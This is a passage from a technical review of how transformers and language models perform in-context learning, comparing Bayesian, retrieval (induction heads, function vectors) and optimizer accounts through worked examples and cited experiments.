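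A transformer with 2.8 million weights learned to track these odds. The uncertainty of its forecasts, measured as entropy, differed from the ideal by 0.12 bits on average, and a larger network with 152 million weights reduced the difference to 0.005 bits. The researchers then relabeled the 16 symbols at random in every sequence and added a header that gave the new order. Relabeling makes no difference to an ideal Bayesian that can read the header. But the transformer's error rose to 1.28 bits, and a network with 316 million weights still had an error of 1.17 bits.

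Dalal and colleagues narrowed down the cause. When the relabeling stayed the same across sequences, the error was only 0.009 bits. A network trained only to translate the symbols using the header did so perfectly, but one trained to translate and then add got 18.6% right, where guessing would get 6.25%. The networks also handled changing labels when the rule was about relations instead of arithmetic, such as swapping symbols in pairs. The Bayesian forecast was optimal in every version of the task, but the trained networks matched it only in some. More capacity didn't help, which suggests that the unmet condition was that training must reach the optimum.

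They also gave such tasks to frontier language models. The models' forecasts were qualitatively Bayesian, but their errors were about 55 times those of the purpose-trained network. The comparison is rough because the researchers could see only each model's few most probable tokens.

### Prompts that don't look like training text

A prompt that lists worked examples is unlike most of the text a model learns from. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) asked whether a model that had perfectly learned its training distribution would still identify the task from such a prompt. In their illustration, biographies in the training data run from name to nationality to occupation. The prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was" instead jumps repeatedly from a nationality to a new name, which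 biographies rarely do.

Their training distribution is a mixture of hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes at random from step to step and each state emits tokens with its own probabilities. The latent task θ, which they call a concept, sets the probabilities of moving between states. The language model has to infer θ to continue a document coherently, and in-context learning happens when it infers the θ that the examples in a prompt share.

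The proof compares each rival concept θ with the true one, θ*. After a prompt Sₙ with n examples, the likelihood of the rival relative to that of the true concept is

P(Sₙ | θ) / P(Sₙ | θ*) = exp(n · rₙ)

where rₙ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If rₙ settles at a negative number, the rival's weight in the posterior shrinks exponentially. Two things determine rₙ. The tokens inside each example favor θ* by an amount equal to a sum of KL divergences, one per token. The unnatural joins between examples can favor the rival, but only by a bounded amount per join. If the first amount exceeds the second for every rival, the model's top prediction becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows. Suppose each example favors θ* by 3 units of log-likelihood and each join costs at most 2. After ten examples the rival's relative weight has fallen by a factor of at least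 e¹⁰, about 22,000. Longer examples help, because they contain more evidence for the same number of joins.

The theorem assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept is among those in training. It covers only the top prediction, so the model's probabilities could still be inaccurate.

Xie and colleagues built a dataset called GINC, with about ten million tokens from five concepts, to test the theory on real networks. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts, but stayed flat when the training data contained only one concept. In-context learning also failed when the training documents consisted of random transitions, so varied data isn't enough on its own. It failed again on prompts from new concepts, which fits the Bayesian account because Bayesian inference with a prior over five concepts can't infer a sixth.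 This also means that "learning" here amounts to identifying a concept the network already learned in training.

The networks' accuracy also shows that the training loss barely constrains how they handle unusual contexts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples in the prompt, a 12-layer transformer with a validation loss of 1.33 got 81% right, while a recurrent network with a slightly worse loss of 1.35 got 96%. Both were about equally close to the ideal on ordinary documents. Prompts are so rare under the training distribution that two networks can handle them very differently with almost no difference in loss.

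Reordering the same four examples changed a small transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40%, much like GPT-3's known sensitivity to order. Even the exact predictor depends somewhat on order in this setting, because it treats the prompt as one continuous document in which each example affects how the next is likely to begin.

### Is there a prior for everything?

Nobody knows the prior of a language model trained on internet text, and critics can object that this makes the Bayesian account unfalsifiable. If a model forecasts heads with probability 0.9 after seeing heads, heads, tails, a defender can say that it started out nearly certain the coin lands heads 90% of the time. Critics can also point out that any language model's next-token probabilities multiply to give a probability for every text. If that distribution is treated as the only hypothesis, with a prior of one, the model is trivially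 Bayesian whatever it predicts.

The reply is that once the hypotheses are restricted, some properties hold under any prior. Suppose the model treats a series of coin flips as exchangeable, so that only the number of heads and tails matters and not their order. De Finetti's theorem states that a predictor treats an infinite series as exchangeable if and only if it is equivalent to a Bayesian with some prior over sources of independent draws. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, derived tests from a consequence of exchangeability, the martingale property:

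P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = P(xₙ₊ₖ | x₁, …, xₙ) for every k

The forecast for the next flip must equal the forecast for any later flip, averaged over the possible flips in between. Flips that the model generates itself add no information about the coin, so its average forecast shouldn't change.

With the two coins, the forecast after heads, heads, tails was 0.63. If the next flip is heads, the forecast rises to 0.69, and if it is tails, it falls to 0.52. The average, weighted by the probability of each flip, is 0.63 × 0.69 + 0.37 × 0.52, which is 0.63 again, up to rounding. The average would equal the current forecast under any other prior too.

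The test can rule out a predictor that looks Bayesian at first. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises the possibility that a language model predicts from only the most probable hypothesis. After heads, heads, tails, such a model would give heads a probability of 0.8. Another heads would leave that forecast at 0.8, but another tails would make the second coin more probable and lower the forecast to 0.4. The average next forecast is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. The model fails the test because this differs from its current forecast of 0.8.

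Falck and colleagues showed 50 flips of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 to language models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had them generate 25 or 100 more. They checked whether the average drifted and whether a generated flip was as strongly correlated with distant flips as with the next one, as it should be if only the coin's bias connects them. To set limits on how much deviation chance could explain, they ran the same procedure on a Bayesian model with a uniform prior. The choice of prior barely matters with 50 flips, since a very different one moved the limits by only about 0.0001.

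With 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the limits, and the main exception was GPT-4 at biases of 0.3 and 0.5. With 100 flips, violations were much more common. In a second experiment, which used numbers from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. In a third, which used short patient records with a symptom and a disease, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated. In a further test, Llama 2's and GPT-3.5's uncertainty about a fair coin shrank more slowly with more data than Bayes' rule allows. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in language models is not Bayesian.

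The long runs are only weak evidence that the models aren't Bayesian, for a reason Falck and colleagues give themselves. If a model has even a 1% chance of leaving the task at each step, it does so in 22% of runs of 25 steps and 63% of runs of 100. Such a model could still make good Bayesian forecasts about coins most of the time. The short runs matter more, and their results depend on the kind of data. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on coins. That would fit the derivation, which gives no reason to expect Bayesian forecasts from a model that developers have since trained for something else.

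A defender of the Bayesian account can still drop the assumption of exchangeability. Most text changes topic, so a model could reasonably treat a series of flips as coming from a source that may change. The test rules out Bayesian inference about a fixed coin under any prior, but no test could rule out Bayesian inference under every possible set of hypotheses.

### Coin flips in language models

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) looked at the updates more directly in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. Every model they tested favored heads before seeing any flips. Telling a model how often the coin lands heads made little difference unless the model was instruction-tuned. Three example flips helped a good deal, but even after 100, the forecasts didn't fully match the coin's bias.

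They then showed models 100 flips of a coin whose probability of heads changed from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which adds one to a count after each flip, didn't fit the forecasts well. A version with forgetting did, in some cases almost perfectly. It multiplies both counts by a factor γ before adding the new flip:

heads ← γ · heads + 1 if the flip is heads, and γ · heads otherwise

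The count for tails works the same way. The best-fitting γ ranged from 0.31 for an instruction-tuned Gemma model to 0.91 for an instruction-tuned Mistral model.

Gupta and colleagues describe this as a slight discount and attribute most of the models' errors to bad priors, not faulty updates. Their numbers suggest the updates matter more than that. With γ = 0.91, a flip from ten steps ago counts 39% as much as the latest one, and the model never has more than about 11 flips' worth of evidence. With γ = 0.31, a flip from three steps ago counts only 3% as much. Some discounting is sensible when the coin changes, but at γ = 0.31 the model is mostly tracking the last flip or two.

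Forgetting of this kind passes the martingale test. Suppose the counts start at one imaginary heads and one tails, and γ is 0.5. The forecast is 0.5, and after one flip it becomes 0.75 or 0.25, which average to 0.5. But the forecast is 0.375 after heads then tails, and 0.625 after tails then heads. A Bayesian who assumes a fixed coin and starts with the same counts would forecast 0.5 in both cases. So a model can pass Falck and colleagues' test without doing Bayesian inference about a fixed coin, and detecting this requires testing whether its forecasts depend on the order of the flips.

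*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) used coins with fixed biases. It gave seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion weights 100 flips, one per turn of a conversation, and compared their forecasts with those of a Bayesian with a uniform prior. All the models' forecasts tended to move in the right direction, and larger models distinguished the coins more clearly. But the smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger models' often overshot toward 0 or 1.

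A different prior can't easily explain the overshooting. After 75 heads in 100 flips, a uniform prior gives a forecast of 76/102 = 0.745. Adding ten imaginary heads to the prior raises this only to 0.77. To forecast about 0.95, a Bayesian who assumes the coin's bias is fixed would need a prior that gives almost no weight to biases near 0.75, which fit the data best. The smaller models also gave visibly different forecasts when they received the same flips in one prompt instead of one per turn, although the evidence about the coin was identical.

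These results are consistent with a weaker claim, that language models shift their forecasts in the direction Bayes' rule requires and roughly in line with the evidence. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) turned a claim of this kind into a predictive formula. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fit a persona, such as one that believes life has no meaning, and measured how likely the model was to answer a new question in character. They combined this with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations during the forward pass. The vector is the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts.

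In odds form, Bayes' rule adds the log prior odds to the log of the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues proposed that examples add evidence and that steering shifts the prior:

log odds of the persona = b + a·m + γ N^(1−α)

Here b is the log prior odds, m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and a, γ and α are constants to fit. (This γ scales the evidence and is not a forgetting factor.) Suppose b is −4, so the model starts in character about 2% of the time, and let γ and α both be 0.5. Without steering, the persona becomes more likely than not after 64 examples, since 0.5 × √64 = 4. Steering that adds 1 to the log odds lowers this to 36. The behavior changes quickly around that point, because a small change in log odds changes the probability most when the odds are about even.

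The formula predicted the model's behavior at steering strengths left out of the fit, with an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas. It also predicted how many examples the model needed to switch, with a correlation of 0.97.

The fit is impressive for a formula with four constants, but the formula differs from exact Bayesian updating. If the examples were independent evidence, α would be zero and every example would count equally, whereas in the fitted formula later examples add less and less. The formula also describes averages over many prompts, and individual responses could be much less orderly. Additivity in log odds doesn't require Bayes' rule either. Ordinary logistic regression is also additive in log odds, and a transformer uses a softmax to turn a sum of contributions in its residual stream into probabilities.

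### Behaving like a Bayesian and representing a posterior

As the urn example showed, a network that only counts can still give Bayesian forecasts. Different posteriors can also give the same forecast. Someone certain that a coin has a bias of 0.6 and someone split evenly between 0.8 and 0.4 would both forecast 0.6, but another flip would change only the second person's forecast.

In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) estimate the whole posterior using only a network's outputs. They sample many long continuations of a prompt from a trained network and estimate the task from each completed sequence, for example by the share of heads in a series of coin flips. The distribution of these estimates approximates the posterior implied by the network's predictions, and starting from an empty prompt gives the implied prior. For a transformer trained on coins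 with every bias equally likely, both closely matched the exact prior and posterior. After a prompt with 5 heads in 32 flips, the estimates clustered around the correct value with the correct spread.

Aswadi and colleagues repeated this with transformers trained on urns, linear regression and Markov chains. When training covered only a few tasks, the implied prior matched those tasks, as it would for a memorizing predictor. On regression prompts unlike those in training, the implied posterior matched neither a memorizing predictor's posterior nor a generalizing one's. The method is valid only if the network's continuations are approximately exchangeable, or meet a similar condition for Markov chains, which is hard to verify. The researchers can't tell whether the network or the method failed in the regression case, and they don't know whether the method would work on language models.

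Even a perfect match would only describe the network's behavior, so researchers have to look at the activations to find out whether the network represents a posterior. According to Aswadi and colleagues, Shai and colleagues trained transformers on a hidden Markov model and recovered the exact posterior over its hidden states from the residual stream with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the activations. The probe shows that the activations contain this information in an accessible form, but not that the network uses it. For coins, the posterior is a function of the counts, so a flexible enough probe would recover it from a network that only counts.

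Mikulik and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they fitted maps that translated the ideal agent's internal state into the network's state and back. In the bandit tasks, the translated states often matched about as well for untrained networks as for trained ones, presumably because even a random recurrent network retains some information about its inputs. A better test is whether the translated state also makes the network produce the right output. Trained networks passed this test, and Mikulik and colleagues concluded that each system could approximately simulate the other.

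The most direct evidence comes from Bigelow and colleagues, who changed Llama-3.1-8B's activations by adding a steering vector. This shifted the log odds of the model's answers by about the same amount however many examples the prompt contained, as a change in the prior should. The result suggests that the model has an internal quantity that works somewhat like the log odds of a persona, but it doesn't show how the model computes that quantity from the examples. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers and stopped working when the vector was too large. It had no clear effect in another model, Phi-4-mini-instruct.

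## The retrieval account: copying from the context and recalling a known task

The retrieval account starts from the circuits that produce a network's predictions, which the Bayesian account does not specify. Retrieval has two parts, copying from the context and recalling a known task, and they depend on mostly different attention heads.

### How an induction head copies

Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. An induction head raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. More generally, it completes the pattern A B … A with B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit that does this with two heads in different layers:

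1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it. At the position of B, it writes into the residual stream that the preceding token was A.
2. At the second A, the induction head's query matches positions that follow an A. The key at B's position now contains that information, so the head attends to B.
3. The value at that position identifies the token B, and the head's output raises B's probability.

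The circuit needs two attention layers because an earlier layer has to put the information about A into the key at B. The circuit works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by a test on random tokens. They show the model a random sequence twice and look for heads that, during the repeat, attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and make that token more probable.

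"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning as how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. It tracked this difference during the training of 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion weights. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same short period of training.

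Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads cause the improvement by changing the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous token's key, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models, which otherwise barely improve with context, did improve, and the jump came earlier in training in deeper models. Removing the induction heads from small models without feedforward blocks eliminated almost all in-context learning.

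The researchers did no such ablations on their largest models. They also point out that other multi-head circuits may have formed in the same window, so the evidence for large models is mostly correlational.

Copying sometimes makes predictions worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows the first two occurrences of "Mrs", so the models became worse during this window at predicting "Potter" when "Mrs Potter" first appears.

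### From copying to averaging

When A has occurred several times with different successors, a head can attend to all of them at once. Its output is then an average, which *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) writes as

P(B next | A now) = (number of times B followed A) / (number of times anything followed A)

If B followed A three times and C followed it once, the head gives B a probability of 3/4. Gibson and colleagues' networks used heads like this on Markov chains, as did the networks in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024). *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the heads also smooth the counts by giving some weight to partial matches and using a marker at the start of the sequence to add imaginary observations. If the marker adds one observation for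 each possible token, the result is the same Bayesian forecast as in the urn example, so a head that copies can compute a Bayesian answer.

Heads can also match text by meaning or category. In their 13-billion-weight model, Olsson and colleagues gave one head the same sentence in English, French and German, and it attended to the word in the earlier language that corresponded to the next word in the translation. Another head handled lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number encodes whether the line pairs a month or a color with an animal or a fruit. At the colon, about 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the correct category. Both heads also passed the random-token test.

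Olsson and colleagues suggest that most in-context learning in large models may be a kind of nearest-neighbor prediction, in which induction heads find something similar earlier in the context and copy what followed. But they hand-picked the heads they give as examples, so the examples show only that induction heads can do more than literal copying.

### A task as a vector

Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model can answer "Yellow", a word it can't have copied because the prompt doesn't contain it. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) proposes that the early layers compress the examples into a single vector representing the task, and that the later layers apply this task to the query.

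They tested this by running the prompt with a dummy query, such as "Plum", and saving the activation at the final arrow in a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrote the activation at the arrow with the saved one. The second run includes no examples, so everything specific to the task has to come from the saved activation, which contains no information about corn.

Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary prompting. With neither examples nor a vector, the models reached only 10–20%. Hendel and colleagues also tested what happened when the vector and the examples came from different tasks. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense but the vector came from a task that called for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other conflicts,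 the model performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced such vectors to particular attention heads. They first averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task. Next they shuffled the labels in the examples, which hides the task, and replaced the output of one head at a time with its saved average. The head's score is the probability it restores:

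score = P(correct | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(correct | shuffled prompt)

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, they took the 10 highest-scoring heads out of 448 and added up their average outputs for the task. The sum is the function vector. They inserted it by adding it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers. Accuracy, averaged over six tasks such as naming antonyms and capitals, rose sharply:

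| Model | Shuffled labels | With vector | No examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures count only questions the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of the model's existing ability the vector can restore.

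The vector seems to start a computation rather than supply its result. Inserting it in late layers had little effect, presumably because too few layers remained to complete the computation. The vector also comes from prompts about other words, so the model must retrieve the antonym of a new word from its weights.

It is still unclear how abstract the retrieved task is. Todd and colleagues tested the vectors on 20 prompt templates with different labels and separators. Without examples, GPT-J's accuracy was still 40% with the vector, compared with 6.2% without it. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) varied the format more, using open-ended questions in English and in another language, as well as multiple-choice questions. In four models with up to 72 billion weights, function vectors for the same relation from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly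 at right angles, meaning they had almost nothing in common.

In one example, the model has to respond to "salty" after a mixture of antonym examples and French translations. An antonym function vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts raised the probability of the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. A different set of heads represented the antonym relation more consistently across formats. Vectors from those heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 49 points when taken from multiple-choice and English prompts, and by 54 points when taken from French ones. But they usually had weaker effects than function vectors in the original format, and they had very little effect without examples. So the heads that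 drive performance seem to encode the task together with the form of the answer.

A function vector also doesn't prove that the model already knew the task. According to *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), such vectors also form, though noisily, in small transformers trained from scratch on linear regression. When every prompt has a new hidden vector w*, the model has no stored task to retrieve, so the function vector would have to carry something like an estimate of w*. A function vector shows that the model summarizes the examples before applying them, but a learned optimizer or an approximate Bayesian calculation could also produce that summary.

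A single vector also cannot represent every task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested tasks that mix a mapping with its reverse. Inserting one vector gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to chance, while the same models solved the tasks when given the examples.

### Wrong labels

If examples serve only to identify a known task, whether their labels are correct should hardly matter. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 16 examples each to six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights, and replaced every label with one drawn at random from the possible labels. A method that learned only from the pairing of inputs and labels would then do no better than guessing.

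Over 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, performance fell by only 0–5 points in nearly all cases, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences usually lowered it by 3–16 points, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5–16 points when the models predicted the label directly from the input. The examples apparently helped mainly by indicating what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible.

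Some of these losses are small because several of the models barely beat guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so their accuracy had little room to fall. GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong, so it made some use of the pairing of inputs with labels.

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separated two abilities that a model can use together when the examples are correctly labeled. Task recognition uses only the kinds of inputs and labels in the prompt, whereas task learning uses how they are paired. When the labels are random, the model can rely only on recognition. To isolate learning, they kept the correct pairing but replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols such as digits, reassigned at random in every prompt, and removed all instructions.

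In tests of GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 datasets, accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and as the number of examples increased. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by about 10 points after eight examples. Accuracy with arbitrary symbols rose with both model size and the number of examples, and for the largest models with 32 examples it was well above the accuracy with random labels.

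Reversing the labels is a harsher test. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2023) labeled every positive example negative and every negative one positive, but still scored answers against the true labels. A model that follows the examples should then fall below 50% accuracy, while one that relies on what it already knows should keep its accuracy. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, but GPT-3 models never fell clearly below chance. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that reversed labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse.

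Further training can affect the two abilities differently. With reversed labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, while their instruction-tuned versions stayed at or above chance. Instruction tuning also improved accuracy when the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". Wei and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthens both abilities, but strengthens the use of prior knowledge more. The two abilities may also interfere with each other during pretraining. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) report in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that recognition and learning compete at that stage, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

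These replies refute the general claim that labels don't matter, but they are weaker evidence that models learn new tasks. A model already has the concept of sentiment, so to label reviews "foo" and "bar" it only has to notice that the examples differ in sentiment and learn which of the two words means positive. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call learning could be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the examples back to concepts from pretraining. Wei and colleagues also found that large enough models can classify inputs by a linear rule even when the labels are meaningless. This is better evidence of learning, because such a rule needn't correspond to any familiar category.

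### Which heads matter for few-shot learning

Induction heads and function-vector heads both seem to contribute to in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested the effect of removing each kind from 12 Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights.

They gave every head an induction score, based on its attention in repeated random text, and a function-vector score, calculated as in Todd and colleagues' experiment. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. In the rest, 5–15% of the top heads overlapped. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

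The evaluation used 19 natural-language tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt. Yin and Steinhardt calculated the function-vector scores on 26 other tasks. They disabled between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by replacing each head's output with its average across the task data.

When they removed the top heads of each kind, accuracy fell most without function-vector heads, but removing induction heads also did more harm than removing random ones. They then repeated the experiment, sparing any induction heads that were also among the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion weights, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing the remaining function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two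 kinds mattered about equally.

This conflicts with earlier ablations. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) found that removing a small fraction of induction heads reduced the gain from examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks, a figure reported in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025). Yin and Steinhardt explain the conflict by arguing that such experiments also removed heads that carry function vectors. The kind of task may matter too, because copying helps more with abstract patterns than with antonyms.

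The conflict with Olsson and colleagues comes mostly from how in-context learning is measured. When Yin and Steinhardt used the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, although the gap between the two kinds of head shrank as models grew. A plausible reason is that names and phrases recur in ordinary text, so copying makes later tokens easier to predict, whereas the answer to a few-shot question is often absent from the prompt. A model can therefore lose much of its ability to answer few-shot questions and still use earlier text to predict later tokens, or the reverse.

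Yin and Steinhardt's comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads. They selected those heads by their effect on few-shot tasks, but selected induction heads by where they attend in random text. The first method was very likely to find heads that matter more for few-shot accuracy. Using separate tasks for selection and evaluation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the tasks are similar. The stronger finding is that ablating induction heads has little effect on few-shot accuracy when the heads that belong to both groups are left intact.

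The two kinds of head may still be related through training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores that later declined, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning to copy may help models learn the more complex mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may continue to do both jobs, with their induction scores falling only because their attention becomes more varied. This second explanation doesn't easily account for why removing function-vector heads with low induction scores does so much damage. A more direct test would be to prevent induction heads from forming and check whether function vectors still emerge.

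Sabry and Belz did nearly the opposite experiment, encouraging induction heads to form. They trained models with 130 million to 1 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with short, repeating random sequences, keeping total computation fixed. The added sequences reliably increased induction-head activity but didn't consistently improve few-shot performance. On simple tasks like those of Todd and colleagues, the 1-billion-weight model trained only on ordinary text did best.

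Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt performance more than removing random heads, and the drop was largest in the models trained only on natural text. The extra copying heads in the other models therefore seem to have been mostly redundant. A high induction score shows what a head can do on random text, but not how much the model depends on that head.

That dependence also varies with architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard model with a grown model and a looped model. The grown model starts shallow and repeatedly duplicates layers during training, while the looped model applies the same block of layers more than once in each forward pass. In the main comparison, the standard model had 3 billion weights, and all three models performed the same number of layer applications.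 The grown model's 12 strongest induction heads descended from four heads in the original four-layer network.

Kapl and colleagues repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, again leaving overlapping heads intact. Removing larger fractions of induction heads lowered few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. In all three models, function-vector heads still mattered more for few-shot tasks. But in the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually became more important for predicting tokens late in a long text.

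### Tasks that no stored rule fits

In its strictest form, the retrieval account holds that a prompt can only select a task the model already knows. Xie and colleagues' small networks fit this account because they failed on new concepts, but Garg and colleagues' regression networks could handle new hidden vectors. Researchers can test the account in language models by using random tokens, because the weights are unlikely to hold anything useful about them.

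*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 could continue patterns such as ABA or ABB, built from random tokens. The model saw two complete examples of a pattern and the first two items of a third. For instance, after "cat dog cat" and "pen sky pen", the correct continuation of "hat car" is "hat". The model was right 95% of the time.

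The researchers describe three stages. In early layers, heads compare the items within each example and mark the third item with its role, A or B. Heads in the middle layers then do what induction heads do, but with roles instead of tokens, and predict that the next item has role A. Later heads look up which token has that role in the unfinished example. Transplanting activations from a prompt with the other rule shifted the model's answer toward the token that rule required. The middle-layer heads were distinct from ordinary induction heads.

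Copying can also depend on a wider context. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, built sequences by shuffling repeated chunks of random tokens, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". Here c comes before a in one chunk and before b in another, so counting what has followed c isn't enough to predict the next token. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights still learned to predict these sequences. Some of the models' later induction heads gradually came to attend to successors from the right kind of chunk.

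Disabling all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance accuracy and severely impaired the largest, while disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. The induction heads depended on earlier heads that carry forward information about the preceding tokens. When the researchers disabled one of these earlier heads in the 1.5-billion-weight model, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick the ones from the right chunk. Induction heads are therefore essential for this task, although Yin and Steinhardt found that they contribute little to naming antonyms or capitals.

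Kapl and colleagues tested whether networks learn from the context or memorize when they can do either. They trained small transformers to classify images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight labeled images followed by one to classify. When the labels changed at random from prompt to prompt, memorizing which label went with each character could not help, and all the architectures reached nearly 100% accuracy. When each character always had the same label, the networks first learned to use the examples, then gradually lost some of this ability as they stored the associations in their weights. The grown and looped networks retained more of it than the standard network of the same depth.

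The retrieval account can still explain these results if the models retrieve a procedure, but this weakens the account. Random tokens and changing labels rule out stored facts about particular items, but not a stored procedure. Llama may have learned from its training text that a third item often repeats the first, and the image networks were trained to find the example that matches an image and copy that example's label. If a "known task" can be a procedure as general as finding the most similar example and copying its label, then retrieving it amounts to running a learning algorithm.

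## Where the three accounts agree and where they can be told apart

The optimizer account overlaps with both the Bayesian and retrieval accounts, and in linear regression with Gaussian noise the overlap can be exact.

### The same answer from Bayes' rule and gradient descent

Suppose every label is y = wx plus Gaussian noise with variance σ², and the prior for w is N(0, τ²), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ². Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and taking the negative logarithm gives, up to a constant,

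Σᵢ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)² / (2σ²) + w² / (2τ²)

Multiplying this by σ² turns it into the usual squared error plus a penalty on large values of w:

½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)² + ½ (σ²/τ²) w²

Statisticians call the value of w that minimizes this penalized loss the ridge estimate. Setting the slope to zero gives

w = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²/τ²)

The penalized loss is quadratic in w, so the posterior is also Gaussian, and the mean of a Gaussian is at its peak. The ridge estimate is therefore the posterior mean, which minimizes expected squared error. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, state the same result for inputs with many entries and describe it as textbook Bayesian regression.

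Suppose the earlier examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) now have a noise variance of 1, and w has the prior N(0, 1). The ridge estimate is 10/(5 + 1) = 1.67. The gradient of the penalized loss is 6w − 10, so gradient descent from zero with a step size of 0.1 gives 1.0, 1.4, 1.56 and 1.62, and converges to 1.67. A network whose layers carried out these steps would be using an optimizer to perform Bayesian inference.

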